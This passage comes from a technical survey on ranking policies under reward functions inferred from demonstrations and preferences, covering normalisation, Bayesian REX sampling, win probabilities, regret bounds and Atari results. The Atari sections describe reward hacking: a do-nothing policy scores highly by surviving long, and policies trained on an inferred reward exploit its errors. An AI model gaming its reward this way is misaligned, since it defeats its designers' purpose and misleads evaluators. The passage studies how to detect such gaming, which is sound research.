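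We still have to choose the reference set, and that choice can decide which policy wins. Suppose A is the best possible policy under the low-penalty reward and B is the best under the high-penalty one. If we measure both against the random policy from the earlier example (one delivery and five collisions), as Trinh and colleagues would, A's mean normalised regret is 0.104 and B's is 0.076, so B wins. If we instead use the worst possible policy (no deliveries and 33 collisions), A's is 0.024 and B's is 0.044, so A wins.

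### Giving each reward an equal say

Philosophers face a problem of the same form when a person is unsure which moral theory is correct. Each theory assigns numbers to the options, but the theories have no common unit, so philosophers have looked for a principle that would pick out one normalisation. *Statistical normalization methods* proposes a principle of equal say, under which equally probable theories should have equal influence over decisions.

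The article uses this principle to reject normalising by range. In its example, Sophie puts 1 per cent of her belief in an absolute ban on lying and 99 per cent in a version of utilitarianism whose worst outcome is ten billion lives of agony. She can save her family from a murderer at the door by lying. Normalising by range makes the lie as bad under the ban as ten billion lives of agony are under utilitarianism, so Sophie would have to tell the truth even if her belief in the ban were only 0.000001 per cent. The method gives this much influence to any theory that sorts almost everything into two distant groups. A reward that gives a policy 0 if it never hits anything and −1 otherwise would have a similar advantage over one that spreads policies across its range.

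To define "equal say" precisely, the article treats the values each theory assigns to the options as the coordinates of a point. A theory that is indifferent between all the options has no influence and lies on the diagonal, where all the coordinates are equal. A theory's influence grows with its distance from the diagonal. With Euclidean distance, placing every theory at the same distance from the diagonal is equivalent to giving them all the same variance. If we add up absolute differences instead, we have to equalise the mean absolute deviation from the median, and if we count only the largest difference, we have to equalise the range.

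This again requires choosing a norm, now for the values of policies instead of the weights of features. The article acknowledges that Euclidean distance is not obviously the right choice, but gives a second argument for variance, based on voting power. A tiny increase in the probability of any theory should improve the expected outcome by the same amount, as measured by that theory, and under some assumptions only variance normalisation achieves this. If we count only how often the increase changes the decision, and not how much the change matters, the argument instead supports normalising by the mean absolute difference between options. The article tentatively favours variance.

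The article discusses the objection that we can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. This objection is even stronger for reward functions. Two people who share a robot could each complain if the other's preferences counted for more, but the low-penalty and high-penalty rewards are two guesses about one owner, and at most one of them is right. We'd like to know how much the owner would mind a mistake in each case, and giving the two rewards equal say assumes an answer. Equal say is easier to defend if the rewards stand for different people, or if we only want to prevent an improbable reward with enormous numbers from determining the whole ranking.

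Some rules, such as the Nash social welfare function, don't require a common unit. This function multiplies people's gains over a fallback option. For the robot, we could take C as the fallback. A's leads over C are 6.2 and 0.6, with a product of 3.72, while B's are 4.8 and 3.4, with a product of 16.32. Rescaling either reward multiplies both products by the same number, so B stays ahead in any unit. But the ranking now depends on the choice of fallback, as it previously depended on the choice of unit. If the fallback is the policy with 33 collisions and no deliveries, the products are 891 for A and 852 for B, which puts A ahead.

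Caradonna and Raines show that three rules add up utilities measured in a common unit and differ only in which unit they use: this one, the plain sum of utilities associated with the economist John Harsanyi, and relative utilitarianism, which scales each person's utilities to the same range. For a sufficiently varied group of people whose preferences satisfy the usual axioms for choice under risk, every ranking based on such a unit is one of these three or a simple combination of them. The result narrows the options a lot but doesn't select one.

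### One reward to represent the rest

We could rank policies under a single representative reward instead of comparing them under every plausible one. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the policy with the lowest average regret is the best policy under the mean reward, which they call the reward *centroid*. This is because a policy's average regret is the average of the best attainable values minus the policy's own average value. The first term is the same for every policy, and the second equals the policy's value under the mean reward because values are linear in rewards.

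The centroid explains the earlier averages for the robot, because averaging the weights gives a single compromise penalty for a collision. That penalty is 0.90 deliveries if the weights are scaled so that a delivery is worth 1, 0.69 if their Euclidean length is 1, 0.64 if their absolute values sum to 1, and 0.36 if a collision is worth -1. A and B tie at a penalty of 0.67 deliveries. Choosing a unit therefore means choosing a collision penalty between the two that are consistent with the data.

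With no prior information about the reward, we also have to decide which rewards to average over. The set of rewards that fit a demonstration is unbounded, so it has no mean. A common solution, which Ramachandran and Amir proposed, is to spread probability evenly over all reward functions with values between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this apparently neutral choice can make some policies more likely than others to be best before we see a demonstration.

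They correct the bias by limiting different quantities. Instead of bounding the rewards, they bound the value of each state and the amount by which each action falls short of the best one. For a demonstrator who always acts optimally, every deterministic policy then has the same prior probability. The centroids turn out to have simple formulas:

| Model of the demonstrator | Centroid, after rescaling |
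|---|---|
| Always optimal | 1 for the action the demonstrator takes in a visited state, 0 for the others |
| Maximum causal entropy | log π(x \| s) |
| Ordinary softmax | log π(x \| s) minus the log of the largest probability in that state |

The second formula is the log-policy reward that van der Laan and colleagues use. Under both this model and the ordinary softmax model, the data determine the ranking of policies in the original environment, so averaging the rewards that fit the data doesn't change that ranking.

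When the demonstrator is optimal, the centroid ranks policies in ways the data don't support. If the demonstrator in the three-action task always picks action 1, the centroid assigns the actions rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Actions 2 and 3 tie, though the demonstrator may strongly prefer one of them. An even mixture of actions 1 and 3 beats action 2 by 0.5 to 0, but rewards of 10, 6 and 0 fit the demonstration equally well and put action 2 ahead by 6 to 5. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the centroid identifies a policy that is optimal for the demonstrator in the original environment. But its ranking of the other policies mostly reflects how closely they copy the demonstrator.

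The copying becomes obvious when the environment changes. In a simulation on a ten-by-ten grid, Lazzati and Metelli reversed the arrow actions, so that the action for moving right now moved left. The policy derived from the centroid still tended to repeat the demonstrator's actions in the cells the demonstrator had visited. That is sensible if the demonstrator cared about the actions themselves, but not if the aim was to reach the right-hand side. Fu and colleagues had already found that the log-policy reward can lead to errors in new environments. Lazzati and Metelli present their prior as a mathematical tool for when no other information is available, and don't suggest that real demonstrators' rewards follow it.

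Another candidate for the representative is the *Chebyshev centre* of the plausible rewards, the reward that minimises the largest possible error. Lazzati and Metelli note in their work on robustness that it need not be one of the plausible rewards, so it may fail to explain the data it came from. Like the centroid, it also depends on how we bound the set and measure the error.

### Leaving the order open

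Some evaluators would rather report only the part of the ranking on which all the plausible reward functions agree. Economists have had a similar disagreement since the 1950s, which *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) summarises. Kenneth Arrow held in 1951 that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", while Harsanyi argued in 1955 that we can meaningfully compare people's utilities and add them up. *Quantifying Inefficiency* supports adding utilities, and derives unique weights for each person's utility from their preferences between gambles, without outside information about how strongly they feel.

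The argument against leaving policies A and B unranked is that the owner can install only one program on the robot. The owner will have to choose somehow, and an explicit rule is easier to criticise than a habit or a coin toss. An evaluator who ranks policies only when every plausible reward function agrees may also ignore good evidence, since most owners would want to know if 98 per cent of the posterior favoured B.

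On the other side, Brown and colleagues cite Eckersley, who found impossibility results for aligning a system with human values unless its objective is a set of partially ordered preferences. There is also a practical reason to leave some policies unranked. A makes two more deliveries than B and has three more collisions, so their order depends entirely on whether two deliveries are worth three collisions. Reporting only an average lead of 0.045 hides that question from the one person who can answer it.

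## Computing and reporting the comparison

An evaluator can show the owner how far the data settle the order of the policies by working through six steps:

1. Choose the candidate policies and fix the environment they run in.
2. Run each policy and estimate its feature counts.
3. Sample reward functions from the posterior.
4. Calculate every policy's value under every sampled reward.
5. Compare the policies within each sampled reward.
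6. Report the results along with the conventions behind them.

Fixing the environment includes fixing its starting states, episode length and discount factor. This is also the stage to choose any reference policies for normalised regret.

Estimating the feature counts requires no reward function, only enough episodes. If the number of collisions varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 2, then 100 episodes give A's average to within about 0.4. If the estimate is 3.6 collisions instead of 4, the penalty at which A and B tie rises from 0.67 to 0.77 deliveries, and every sampled reward with a penalty between those numbers ranks A above B instead of below it.

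### Sampling rewards with Bayesian REX

Sampling the rewards used to be the step that took the most computation. The original form of Bayesian IRL solves the whole decision problem again for each proposed reward function, to find out how good the demonstrator's actions would have been under it. For an Atari game, Brown and colleagues estimate that a single sample would take more than ten hours of training on a graphics processor.

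Their alternative is Bayesian Reward Extrapolation, or Bayesian REX, which uses preferences between recordings. To judge a proposed reward function, the program only has to add up the rewards in each recording and check whether the preferred recordings have higher totals.

Brown and colleagues first train the neural network that computes the 64 features of each game screen. They train it partly on the preferences, but a few dozen labels alone could produce features that miss things the demonstrator cares about, so they add four tasks that need no labels: identifying the action that led from one screen to the next, predicting the next screen, estimating how far apart in time two screens are, and reconstructing a screen from its 64 features. They then freeze the network, which leaves only the 64 weights w to infer.

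Next, the program passes each recording through the network once and adds up the features over all its screens to get a total, Φ. The return of a recording is w · Φ, and the Bradley–Terry model turns each pair of returns into the probability of the stated preference. The likelihood of w is the product of these probabilities over all the preferences. With 12 recordings, finding the returns under a new w takes only 12 × 64 = 768 multiplications.

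A Markov chain Monte Carlo algorithm draws the samples. It starts with a random weight vector of length 1, adds a small random number to each weight, and rescales the vector to length 1. If the new vector has a higher posterior probability than the old one, the algorithm moves to it. Otherwise, it moves with a probability equal to the new vector's posterior probability divided by the old one's. Over many repetitions, the chain visits each region of weights in proportion to its posterior probability. Brown and colleagues run 200,000 steps and discard the first 5,000, which still depend on the starting point. They keep every 20th of the rest, 9,750 samples in total, because neighbouring samples are nearly identical.

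The matrix product Wμ then gives a policy's value under every sample, where each row of W is a sampled weight vector and μ is the policy's list of feature counts. Generating 100,000 samples from 66 preferences took about five minutes on a laptop. Adding another policy requires only its feature counts and one more matrix product.

The 66 preferences cover every pair among 12 recordings. Someone who ranks 12 recordings once hasn't made 66 independent judgements, but the likelihood treats the preferences as independent, so the posterior can come out too narrow.

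Brown and colleagues also exclude any weights that give the lowest-ranked recording a negative return, to make it easier to train a new policy on the reward. They argue that this only shifts the range of the returns, but when the weights have length 1, no constant can be freely added to the returns unless one of the features is nearly constant. If the delivery robot's worst recording had three deliveries and four collisions, this rule would exclude every penalty above 0.75 deliveries, and with it most of the rewards that put B ahead of A. An evaluator who only wants to rank existing policies is better off without the rule.

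Bayesian REX also needs recordings of varying quality. Brown and colleagues compared it with standard Bayesian IRL in simulated grid worlds, giving Bayesian REX ranked recordings of random behaviour and standard Bayesian IRL the same number of optimal demonstrations. With two recordings each, the average regret of the learned policy was 1.78 for Bayesian REX and 0.04 for standard Bayesian IRL. This difference is unsurprising because two recordings provide only one comparison. With ten each, both had an average regret of about 0.02.

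Sampling now also takes less computation for evaluators who have demonstrations but no preferences. In *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) sample action values instead of rewards. Computing action values from rewards requires solving the decision problem, whereas computing rewards from action values only requires rearranging the Bellman equation.

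*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* builds on this idea but fits an approximate, bell-shaped posterior over action values, which is fast enough to work from raw pixels. Such approximations can be overconfident. An earlier fast method tied the reward posterior to a single estimate of the action values, which made its variance much too small. A posterior like that would make close comparisons between policies look conclusive. The new method fits its posterior only where it has data, so its developers recommend adding states that the expert never visited. An evaluator would naturally add the states that the candidate policies visit.

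### Comparing policies within each sample

Five sampled rewards are enough to show the calculation, though far too few for a real analysis. Each reward in the table is scaled so that the absolute values of its weights sum to 1.

| Collision penalty, in deliveries | a | c | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | B − C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 7.67 | 6.50 | 2.50 | 4.00 |
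| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 5.33 | 5.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.00 | 3.50 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.50 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

B beats C in every row, even though their ranges overlap. B's value ranges from 1.25 to 6.50 and C's from 0.75 to 2.50, so a chart with a separate bar for each policy would wrongly suggest that their order is uncertain. C reaches 2.50 only when a collision hardly matters, and B is then worth 6.50. Comparing C's best value with B's worst mixes two incompatible assumptions about what the owner wants.

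The evaluator should therefore subtract within each row before summarising. The fraction of positive differences gives each pair's probability of superiority, or win probability. B beats C in all five samples, B beats A in three, and A beats C in three.

With 1,000 independent samples, a win probability near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. If one policy wins in all 1,000, we can be 95 per cent confident that its posterior probability of losing is below 0.3 per cent. Samples from a Markov chain are correlated, so the effective sample size is smaller than the number of samples. A simple way to check whether the chains have run long enough is to start several from different points, since they should then give similar win probabilities.

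Pairing also reduces the error that comes from a limited number of episodes. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI agents, estimates two policies' values from the same runs and subtracts their contributions run by run before calculating the variance. If each estimate has a standard error of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the difference has a standard error of 0.45, compared with 1.41 if the estimates were treated as independent. When each policy needs its own runs, starting both from the same initial states helps similarly, because a difficult start then affects both.

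### A confidence bound on regret

Brown and Niekum measure how far a policy falls short of the best possible one, which win probabilities don't show. They calculate this shortfall, called regret, under each of N sampled rewards and sort the results from smallest to largest. With N = 1,000, the 950th is the obvious estimate of the 95th percentile, but this estimate varies from one set of samples to another, and about half the time it is below the true value.

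A cautious evaluator therefore moves further up the list. The number of samples that fall below the true α-quantile follows a binomial distribution with mean Nα and variance Nα(1 − α). Brown and Niekum approximate it with a normal distribution, which gives the position

k = ⌈ Nα + z √(Nα(1 − α)) − ½ ⌉

The brackets mean rounding up, and a standard normal variable falls below z with probability 1 − δ. For δ = 0.05, z is 1.645. With N = 1,000 and α = 0.95, the sum is 950 + 11.3 − 0.5 = 960.8, so the bound is the 961st smallest regret.

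An exact binomial calculation gives 94.0 per cent confidence for the 961st sample, and the 962nd is the first to exceed 95 per cent. A difference of one place rarely matters in a list of 1,000, but the exact calculation is needed for short lists. With fewer than 59 samples, even the largest regret is not a 95 per cent confidence bound on this quantile.

α sets how cautious the evaluator is about the owner's reward, while δ covers only random error from sampling. With 10,000 samples, k is 9,536, so the bound is almost exactly at the 95th percentile. Drawing more samples can't lower the percentile itself, but more demonstrations can. In Brown and Niekum's grid worlds, the average bound fell from 0.94 with one demonstration to 0.25 with five and 0.13 with nine, and on average it covered the true regret in 98 per cent of trials. An older theoretical guarantee gave bounds of 143, 64 and 48 for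 the same numbers of demonstrations, which are useless because regret in these worlds can't exceed 10.

Separate regret bounds are a poor way to compare two policies, for the same reason that separate value ranges are. Within one sampled reward, both regrets are measured against the same best policy, so subtracting them cancels that policy's value and leaves the difference in value between the two candidates. A pairwise comparison therefore doesn't require finding the best policy, which on an Atari game saves hours of training for every sampled reward.

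### Confidence intervals for value differences

If the demonstrator follows the maximum causal entropy model, we can compare policies using the logarithm of the demonstrator's choice probabilities in place of the reward. We can estimate these probabilities by training a classifier to predict the demonstrator's actions, then use their logarithms to calculate each policy's value. But flexible classifiers smooth their predictions, and the resulting errors don't average out. Van der Laan and colleagues correct for these errors and provide a confidence interval.

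The three-action task shows how the correction works. The demonstrator picks action 3 in 10 per cent of cases, so the policy "always action 3" has a value of log 0.10 = −2.303. A classifier that puts the probability at 12 per cent gives log 0.12 = −2.120, an error of 0.18. Now take fresh recordings and average the quantity

π(x) / π̂₀(x) − 1

where π is the policy we are evaluating and π̂₀ is the classifier's estimate of the demonstrator's policy. The ratio is 1/0.12 when the demonstrator takes action 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average is 0.10/0.12 − 1 = −0.167. Adding this to the estimate gives −2.287, and the error falls to 0.016.

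When a task has several steps, the estimate has three parts:

mean[ V̂(s₀) ] + mean[ ρ̂ (π/π̂₀)( log π̂₀ + γV̂(s′) − Q̂ ) ] + mean[ ρ̂ (π/π̂₀ − 1) ]

Hats mark estimates, and ρ is how often the evaluation policy visits a state relative to how often that state appears in the recordings. The first part is the uncorrected value. The second corrects for any discrepancy between each estimated action value and the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The third is the correction from the example. To compare two policies, the evaluator subtracts their contributions for each recording and calculates the standard error from the differences.

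Like the log-policy method, the interval requires the right model of the demonstrator, a known discount factor and an unchanged environment. Every action also needs at least some minimum probability in every state. The value of τ affects only the units, so an interval that excludes zero does so for any τ. Van der Laan and colleagues fit the classifier and the value estimates on separate recordings and require the error in the log probabilities to shrink faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the number of recordings. Flexible machine-learning methods may be able to meet this requirement because n^(−1/4) is a much slower rate than the n^(−1/2) of a simple average.

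In 300 simulated data sets with 10,000 recordings each, the correction reduced the average error in a fixed policy's value from 0.082 to 0.014. The 95 per cent interval contained the true value 97 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent when there were 5,000 recordings. The method uses neither a prior over rewards nor a norm for the weights, but it needs far more data than the 12 recordings that Brown and colleagues used for each game.

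In one application to real data, Van der Laan and colleagues used 731 episodes of illness among American employees to estimate the effect of ruling out doctor visits for the first three days. With γ = 0.95, the value rose by 0.38, with an interval from 0.29 to 0.47. This value counts only the reward and leaves out the shocks or entropy bonus that also influence choices in the model. With those included, removing an option can't make anyone better off, so the increase isn't evidence that patients would welcome the rule.

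Related estimators use preference data. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) fixes one option's score at zero and corrects the others' estimated scores for bias. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) defines scores that match the Bradley–Terry model when it holds and give the closest fit when it doesn't. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) points out that we can estimate how often raters prefer one policy's answers to another's without assuming the Bradley–Terry model. This win rate requires weaker assumptions, but it measures something different from a policy's value. A policy whose answers are slightly better on 60 per cent of prompts and much worse on the rest could have the higher win rate and the lower value.

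### Choosing β

Once we fix the length of the weights, choosing β means predicting how often the owner makes mistakes. With weights of length 1, the value of a delivery can't exceed 1, so β = 1 implies that the owner prefers nine deliveries to eight, other things being equal, at most 73 per cent of the time. If the owner prefers nine 95 per cent of the time, β must be at least 2.9.

The choice of β can change the win probabilities a great deal. Suppose we spread the prior evenly over positive weights of length 1, which gives A a 37 per cent chance of beating B. If we then learn that the owner preferred a recording with B's counts to one with A's, A's chance falls to 34 per cent if β is 0.1, 17 per cent if it is 1 and 2 per cent if it is 10.

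No value of β is a sensible default for every problem, because its meaning depends on the size of the features. Brown and colleagues used 1 for Atari games, where the features add up over long recordings, and 50 for small grid worlds.

Brown and Niekum tested several settings in grid worlds where the demonstrator took a random action 20 per cent of the time. Settings above 1 and up to 10 gave accurate bounds on regret that were tighter than a worst-case bound. A setting of 50 gave even tighter bounds, but they often fell below the true regret because the method treated the random actions as deliberate. Earlier researchers had used settings from 25 to 500 for expert demonstrations.

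Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) explain in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* why overestimating β is worse than underestimating it. If someone picks an option worth 1 less than the best, that choice has a probability of at most exp(−β) under the true reward. This bound is 37 per cent when β is 1 but less than 0.005 per cent when β is 10, so a single mistake can nearly rule out the true reward. Underestimating β mostly makes the posterior wider than necessary, which leaves more pairs of policies undecided.

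Ghosal and colleagues recommend measuring β by asking people to act on a reward the experimenter knows. In their simulations, five responses to each of four known rewards were enough for the fitted β to perform about as well as the true one. They fit β separately for demonstrations and comparisons, since one may be much harder to give than the other. The known rewards should have the same normalisation as the inferred ones, or the fitted β will be in the wrong units.

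Some mistakes don't fit any β. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a short-sighted person who heads for a small nearby reward without seeing a larger one further away. If we interpret this choice using a softmax model with β = 10, we infer that the two rewards are about equally good. But *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that, under certain conditions, the error in the inferred reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person. That is a reason to improve the model, though a small remaining error could still reverse the order of two policies with similar values.

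The evaluator can repeat the analysis with several values of β and see which orderings of the policies stay the same. The evaluator can also check β by asking the owner about some pairs twice. If the answers agree far more often than the model predicts, β is too low.

### What to report

The examples in this checklist treat the five sampled rewards in the table as the whole posterior.

- State the normalisation of the weights, the units of the features and the prior.
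- Repeat any average or regret bound under a second normalisation. B leads A by an average of 0.42 when the absolute weights sum to 1, but A leads B by 0.53 when a collision costs 1. Rescale the existing samples for this, which leaves the win probabilities alone. Running the sampler again with a different norm also changes the prior and the meaning of β, so report it as a separate check.
- Give β, explain how you chose it, and list any pairs whose order changes at other plausible values.
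- Give the win probability for every pair. B beats C with probability 100 per cent, B beats A with 60 per cent, and A beats C with 60 per cent.
- List the undecided pairs and say what would decide them. If an order needs 95 per cent, only B's lead over C qualifies. The owner can settle the other two by saying whether a collision costs more than 0.67 deliveries, and whether it costs more than 1.75.
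- Don't apply an absolute threshold without a stated unit, such as the value of one delivery.

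## How well inferred rankings have matched true performance

Even a carefully computed ranking can be wrong. To find out how often this happens, researchers need cases where they already know the right order. They have mostly used simulators and video games, where they can hide the score from the learning method and check it afterwards. More recently, they have compared rankings of language models with people's votes.

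Inferred rewards have usually ranked ordinary policies correctly. They have been much less accurate for policies unlike anything in the data, and sometimes for policies trained on the inferred reward.

### Three drivers and one demonstration

In the 2017 driving test by Brown and Niekum, the car travels faster than the traffic on a three-lane highway and has to change lanes to avoid it. The single demonstration changed lanes at random. The simulator had no true reward function to check against, so the correct ranking is the one Brown and Niekum built into the policies, which matches the ranking by number of collisions. The table gives averages over 20 repetitions, and a smaller bound is better.

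| Policy | Collisions | Regret bound from sampled rewards | Worst-case regret bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids other cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
| Ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
| Tries to hit other cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

The bounds from sampled rewards rank the three driving policies correctly, but the worst-case bound ranks the safe policy last, below one that hits cars on purpose.

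Brown and Niekum's worst-case bound is the largest difference between a policy's feature counts and the demonstrator's. This is the most the policy could lose if the absolute values of the reward weights sum to 1, because the least favourable reward puts all its weight on that feature. The car is always in some lane but only occasionally in a collision, so the largest difference tends to come from the lanes. The demonstrator wandered across the highway while the safe policy kept to the right, so the safe policy looks bad under a reward that depends only on lanes. Such a reward would give the demonstrator no reason to dodge traffic, but the worst-case bound does not depend on how well a reward explains the demonstrator's choices.

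The test compares only three policies, so a random guess would order them correctly one time in six. The bounds for the safe and the careless driver are only 0.24 apart. Brown and Niekum report the averages but not how many of the 20 repetitions gave the right order.

### Ranking game-playing programs by a hidden score

Brown and colleagues ran a larger test in 2020 on five Atari games, using Bayesian REX to sample the rewards. For each game they had 12 recordings, ranked from worst to best, with the score hidden from the learning method. To get policies to evaluate, they trained a program on the real score and saved it at four stages, A to D, which became steadily better at the game. They also evaluated a policy that does nothing at all. These are the results for Beam Rider, a shooting game:

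| Policy | Predicted mean | Predicted 5th percentile | True score | Steps per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17.1 | 7.9 | 480.6 | 1,373 |
| B | 22.7 | 11.9 | 703.4 | 1,413 |
| C | 45.5 | 24.9 | 1,828.5 | 2,390 |
| D | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,586.7 | 2,965 |
| Does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 | 99,994 |

Leaving aside the last row, both the mean and the 5th percentile rank policies A to D correctly. That includes two policies that outscored the best of the 12 recordings in the data, which scored 1,332.

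The predicted spacing is wrong, though. D's lead over C is 2.2 times B's lead over A on the predicted means, but 3.4 times on the true scores. Changing the unit or zero point doesn't affect a ratio of differences, so the mismatch is an error in the inferred reward.

The means also rank A to D correctly in Breakout, Enduro and Space Invaders. In Seaquest, C has a higher mean than D (56.0 against 55.8) although its true score is slightly lower (872.2 against 887.6). Brown and colleagues consider this difference in true scores too small for the method to detect. In Enduro and Space Invaders they also included the do-nothing policy and two policies trained on inferred rewards. Both the mean and the 5th percentile rank all seven policies correctly in both games.

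Several features of the test made it easy. Brown and colleagues ranked the recordings by the true score, so the labels contained none of the mistakes people make. The recordings also came from the same kind of training as policies A to D, so they probably show similar play.

Game length alone would also have ranked A to D correctly in Beam Rider, since better players survive longer. But the inferred reward reflects more than survival, because the predicted reward per step rises from 0.012 for A to 0.019 for D. Enduro provides better evidence of this, since the predictions separate A, B and the do-nothing policy even though all three last about 3,322 steps.

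An earlier version of the method did less well in Brown and Niekum's 2019 tests. The predicted means ranked A to D correctly in only two of the five games, although each error swapped two neighbouring policies by a narrow margin. The 5th percentiles were sometimes badly wrong. In Enduro, the policy with the highest true score, 569.7, had the lowest 5th percentile of the six. Brown and Niekum acknowledged that the method was less useful for ranking in some games, and suspected that the features fitted the few available rankings too closely.

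The 2020 version learned its features partly from tasks that need no labels, and its Enduro ranking had no errors. That fits the explanation, but the two versions also normalise the weights differently, so the improvement may not be due to the features alone.

### The policy that does nothing

Brown and colleagues added the do-nothing policy because they had noticed that game length closely tracked the score. If the inferred reward is slightly positive at every step, a policy can earn a high total just by lasting a long time. In Beam Rider, the do-nothing policy never touches the controls and survives until the emulator stops the game after 99,994 steps. It earns about a twelfth as much predicted reward per step as A but plays for 73 times as many steps, so its predicted mean is six times A's and well above D's.

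Ranking the policies by their 5th percentiles would put the do-nothing policy last, far below the others. Some of the sampled rewards make a step of doing nothing slightly good and others make it slightly bad, and this small difference becomes huge over 100,000 steps. Brown and colleagues suggest that such percentile bounds may help to detect *reward hacking*, which means earning a high reward in a way that defeats its purpose.

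The same check fails in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to break rows of bricks and the do-nothing policy never releases the ball. The candidates also included a policy trained on the most probable inferred reward, and it played far better than the others. The "before" columns use the original 12 recordings.

| Policy | True score | Mean, before | 5th percentile, before | Mean, after | 5th percentile, after |
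|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| B | 15.8 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 8.7 | 5.5 |
| C | 27.7 | 10.6 | 5.8 | 18.3 | 12.1 |
| D | 41.2 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 26.3 | 17.1 |
| Trained on inferred reward | 401.0 | 98.2 | −370.2 | 606.8 | 289.1 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 | −5.0 | −13.5 |

Neither the original 5th percentiles nor the original means rank the policies correctly. The 5th percentiles place the best policy last and the do-nothing policy above A, while the means place the best policy first but the do-nothing policy second.

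Brown and colleagues attribute the best policy's low percentile to the data. The best recording scored only 32, so none of the recordings showed a player hitting the top rows of bricks, and the rankings did not rule out that a player should hit only the lower ones. A low percentile can therefore mean either that a policy is bad or only that it behaves unlike the demonstrations. An evaluator who always prefers the higher percentile will tend to reject policies that are much better than the demonstrations.

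To fix this, Brown and colleagues took one recording of each of the two problem policies, ranked one above the original 12 and the other below them, and sampled the rewards again. In the "after" columns, the policies are in the right order on both measures.

This shows that adding recordings to the ranked data can correct the method's errors, but the new recordings came from the two policies it had ranked wrongly, so the test doesn't show that it would rank another strange policy correctly. Somebody also has to notice an error before it can be corrected. The most practical lesson is to watch at least one recording of every candidate policy and add it to the ranked data if the behaviour looks different from the demonstrations.

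In Seaquest, the 5th percentile did not reveal that the do-nothing policy was poor. That policy had a mean of 2,471.6 and a 5th percentile of 842.5, while D, the best of the four ordinary policies, had 55.8 and 25.3. Adding a single ranked recording of 3,000 idle steps moved the do-nothing policy to the bottom, but it also lowered D's mean to 3.2, below B's 3.7 and C's 3.8. Correcting the score of one policy can change the order of the others, so an evaluator should recheck the whole ranking afterwards.

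Brown and colleagues also tried two ways to estimate uncertainty in the reward that take less computation. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a single network, ranked A to D correctly in all five games, slightly better than Bayesian REX. But in three games it ranked the do-nothing policy above all four of them on both measures. An ensemble of five networks gave the do-nothing policy the lowest mean in every game, but in Breakout and Seaquest it ranked A, the weakest of the four ordinary policies, above the other three. The choice between dropout and the ensemble would therefore have depended on whether they were tested only on ordinary policies or only for the do-nothing failure.

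### Good and bad play by a person

One of the researchers then recorded games with deliberately different styles of play. The four Beam Rider games all lasted 1,000 steps:

| Style of play | Predicted mean | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Plays well | 12.4 | 1,092 |
| Tries but plays badly | 10.7 | 396 |
| Moves and fires but avoids hitting enemies | 8.4 | 176 |
| Doesn't shoot and seeks out enemy bullets | 6.6 | 0 |

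The inferred order matches true performance, and the 5th percentiles give the same order. The third player is the most interesting case, because pretending to play involves much of the same movement and firing as playing well.

The method also ranked drivers sensibly in Enduro, a racing game in which the player scores by overtaking. The good driver had a predicted mean of 246.7, ahead of a driver who alternately overtook cars and fell back (230.0), one who stayed beside the last car (190.8) and one who rammed other cars (148.4). The last two both scored 0, so the score alone doesn't determine which is worse.

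The inferred ranking was less accurate for Space Invaders. The researcher played eight games that lasted between 266 and 1,225 steps. Hiding behind a barrier without firing scored 0 but had a predicted mean of 83.0, while shooting only the aliens in two of the columns scored 315 but had a predicted mean of 56.2. The predicted order of the eight games matches the order of their lengths, except that two adjacent games are swapped.

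Brown and colleagues suspected that game length had affected the results, so they repeated the comparison using only the first 600 steps of each game, leaving out the one game that was shorter. The three styles with the highest true scores now had the three highest predictions, but the second and third were swapped. The swap may not be an error, because the true scores are for full games.

Cutting recordings to equal length is an easy way to check for this problem, but it isn't always the right comparison. If surviving longer lets a player shoot more aliens, cutting the recording short removes part of a good player's advantage.

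### Policies trained on the reward that judges them

Inferred rankings can be wrong even when every policy runs for the same number of steps. Brown and colleagues compared three Beam Rider policies over exactly 2,000 steps each. A policy trained on the true score scored 2,135.2 and had a predicted mean of 36.7. A policy trained on the inferred reward scored only 649.4, but its predicted mean (68.1) and 5th percentile were both higher. The third policy moved left and right between two lines of enemy fire, a behavior it had learned from an earlier version of the inferred reward. It scored 2.2, and the method correctly ranked it last.

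The first two were probably ranked in the wrong order for a general reason. Training searches for behaviour with a high inferred reward, and some of what it finds will score highly only because the inferred reward is wrong there. A policy trained on a different reward has not been optimised to exploit those errors. In the 2019 version of Beam Rider, two policies trained on inferred rewards had predicted means of 97.4 and 76.7, compared with 20.7 for D, but their true scores were 878.7 and 1,842.6, compared with 2,618.5 for D.

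This doesn't always happen, since the Enduro and Space Invaders rankings included such policies and were correct. Still, comparing a policy trained on the inferred reward with one that wasn't gives the first an unfair advantage. A fairer comparison would use a reward inferred from separate preferences, preferably with separately learned features, since two reward functions with the same features can be wrong in the same ways.

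### Reward models and people's votes

Language models provide a newer and much larger test. On the website Chatbot Arena, users put a question to two anonymous language models and vote for the better answer, and the site turns the votes into a rating for each model. *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared these ratings with scores from five reward models. For each language model, the paper averaged each reward model's scores over answers to the same 805 instructions. Using the same instructions avoids the problem of arbitrary score levels for different prompts.

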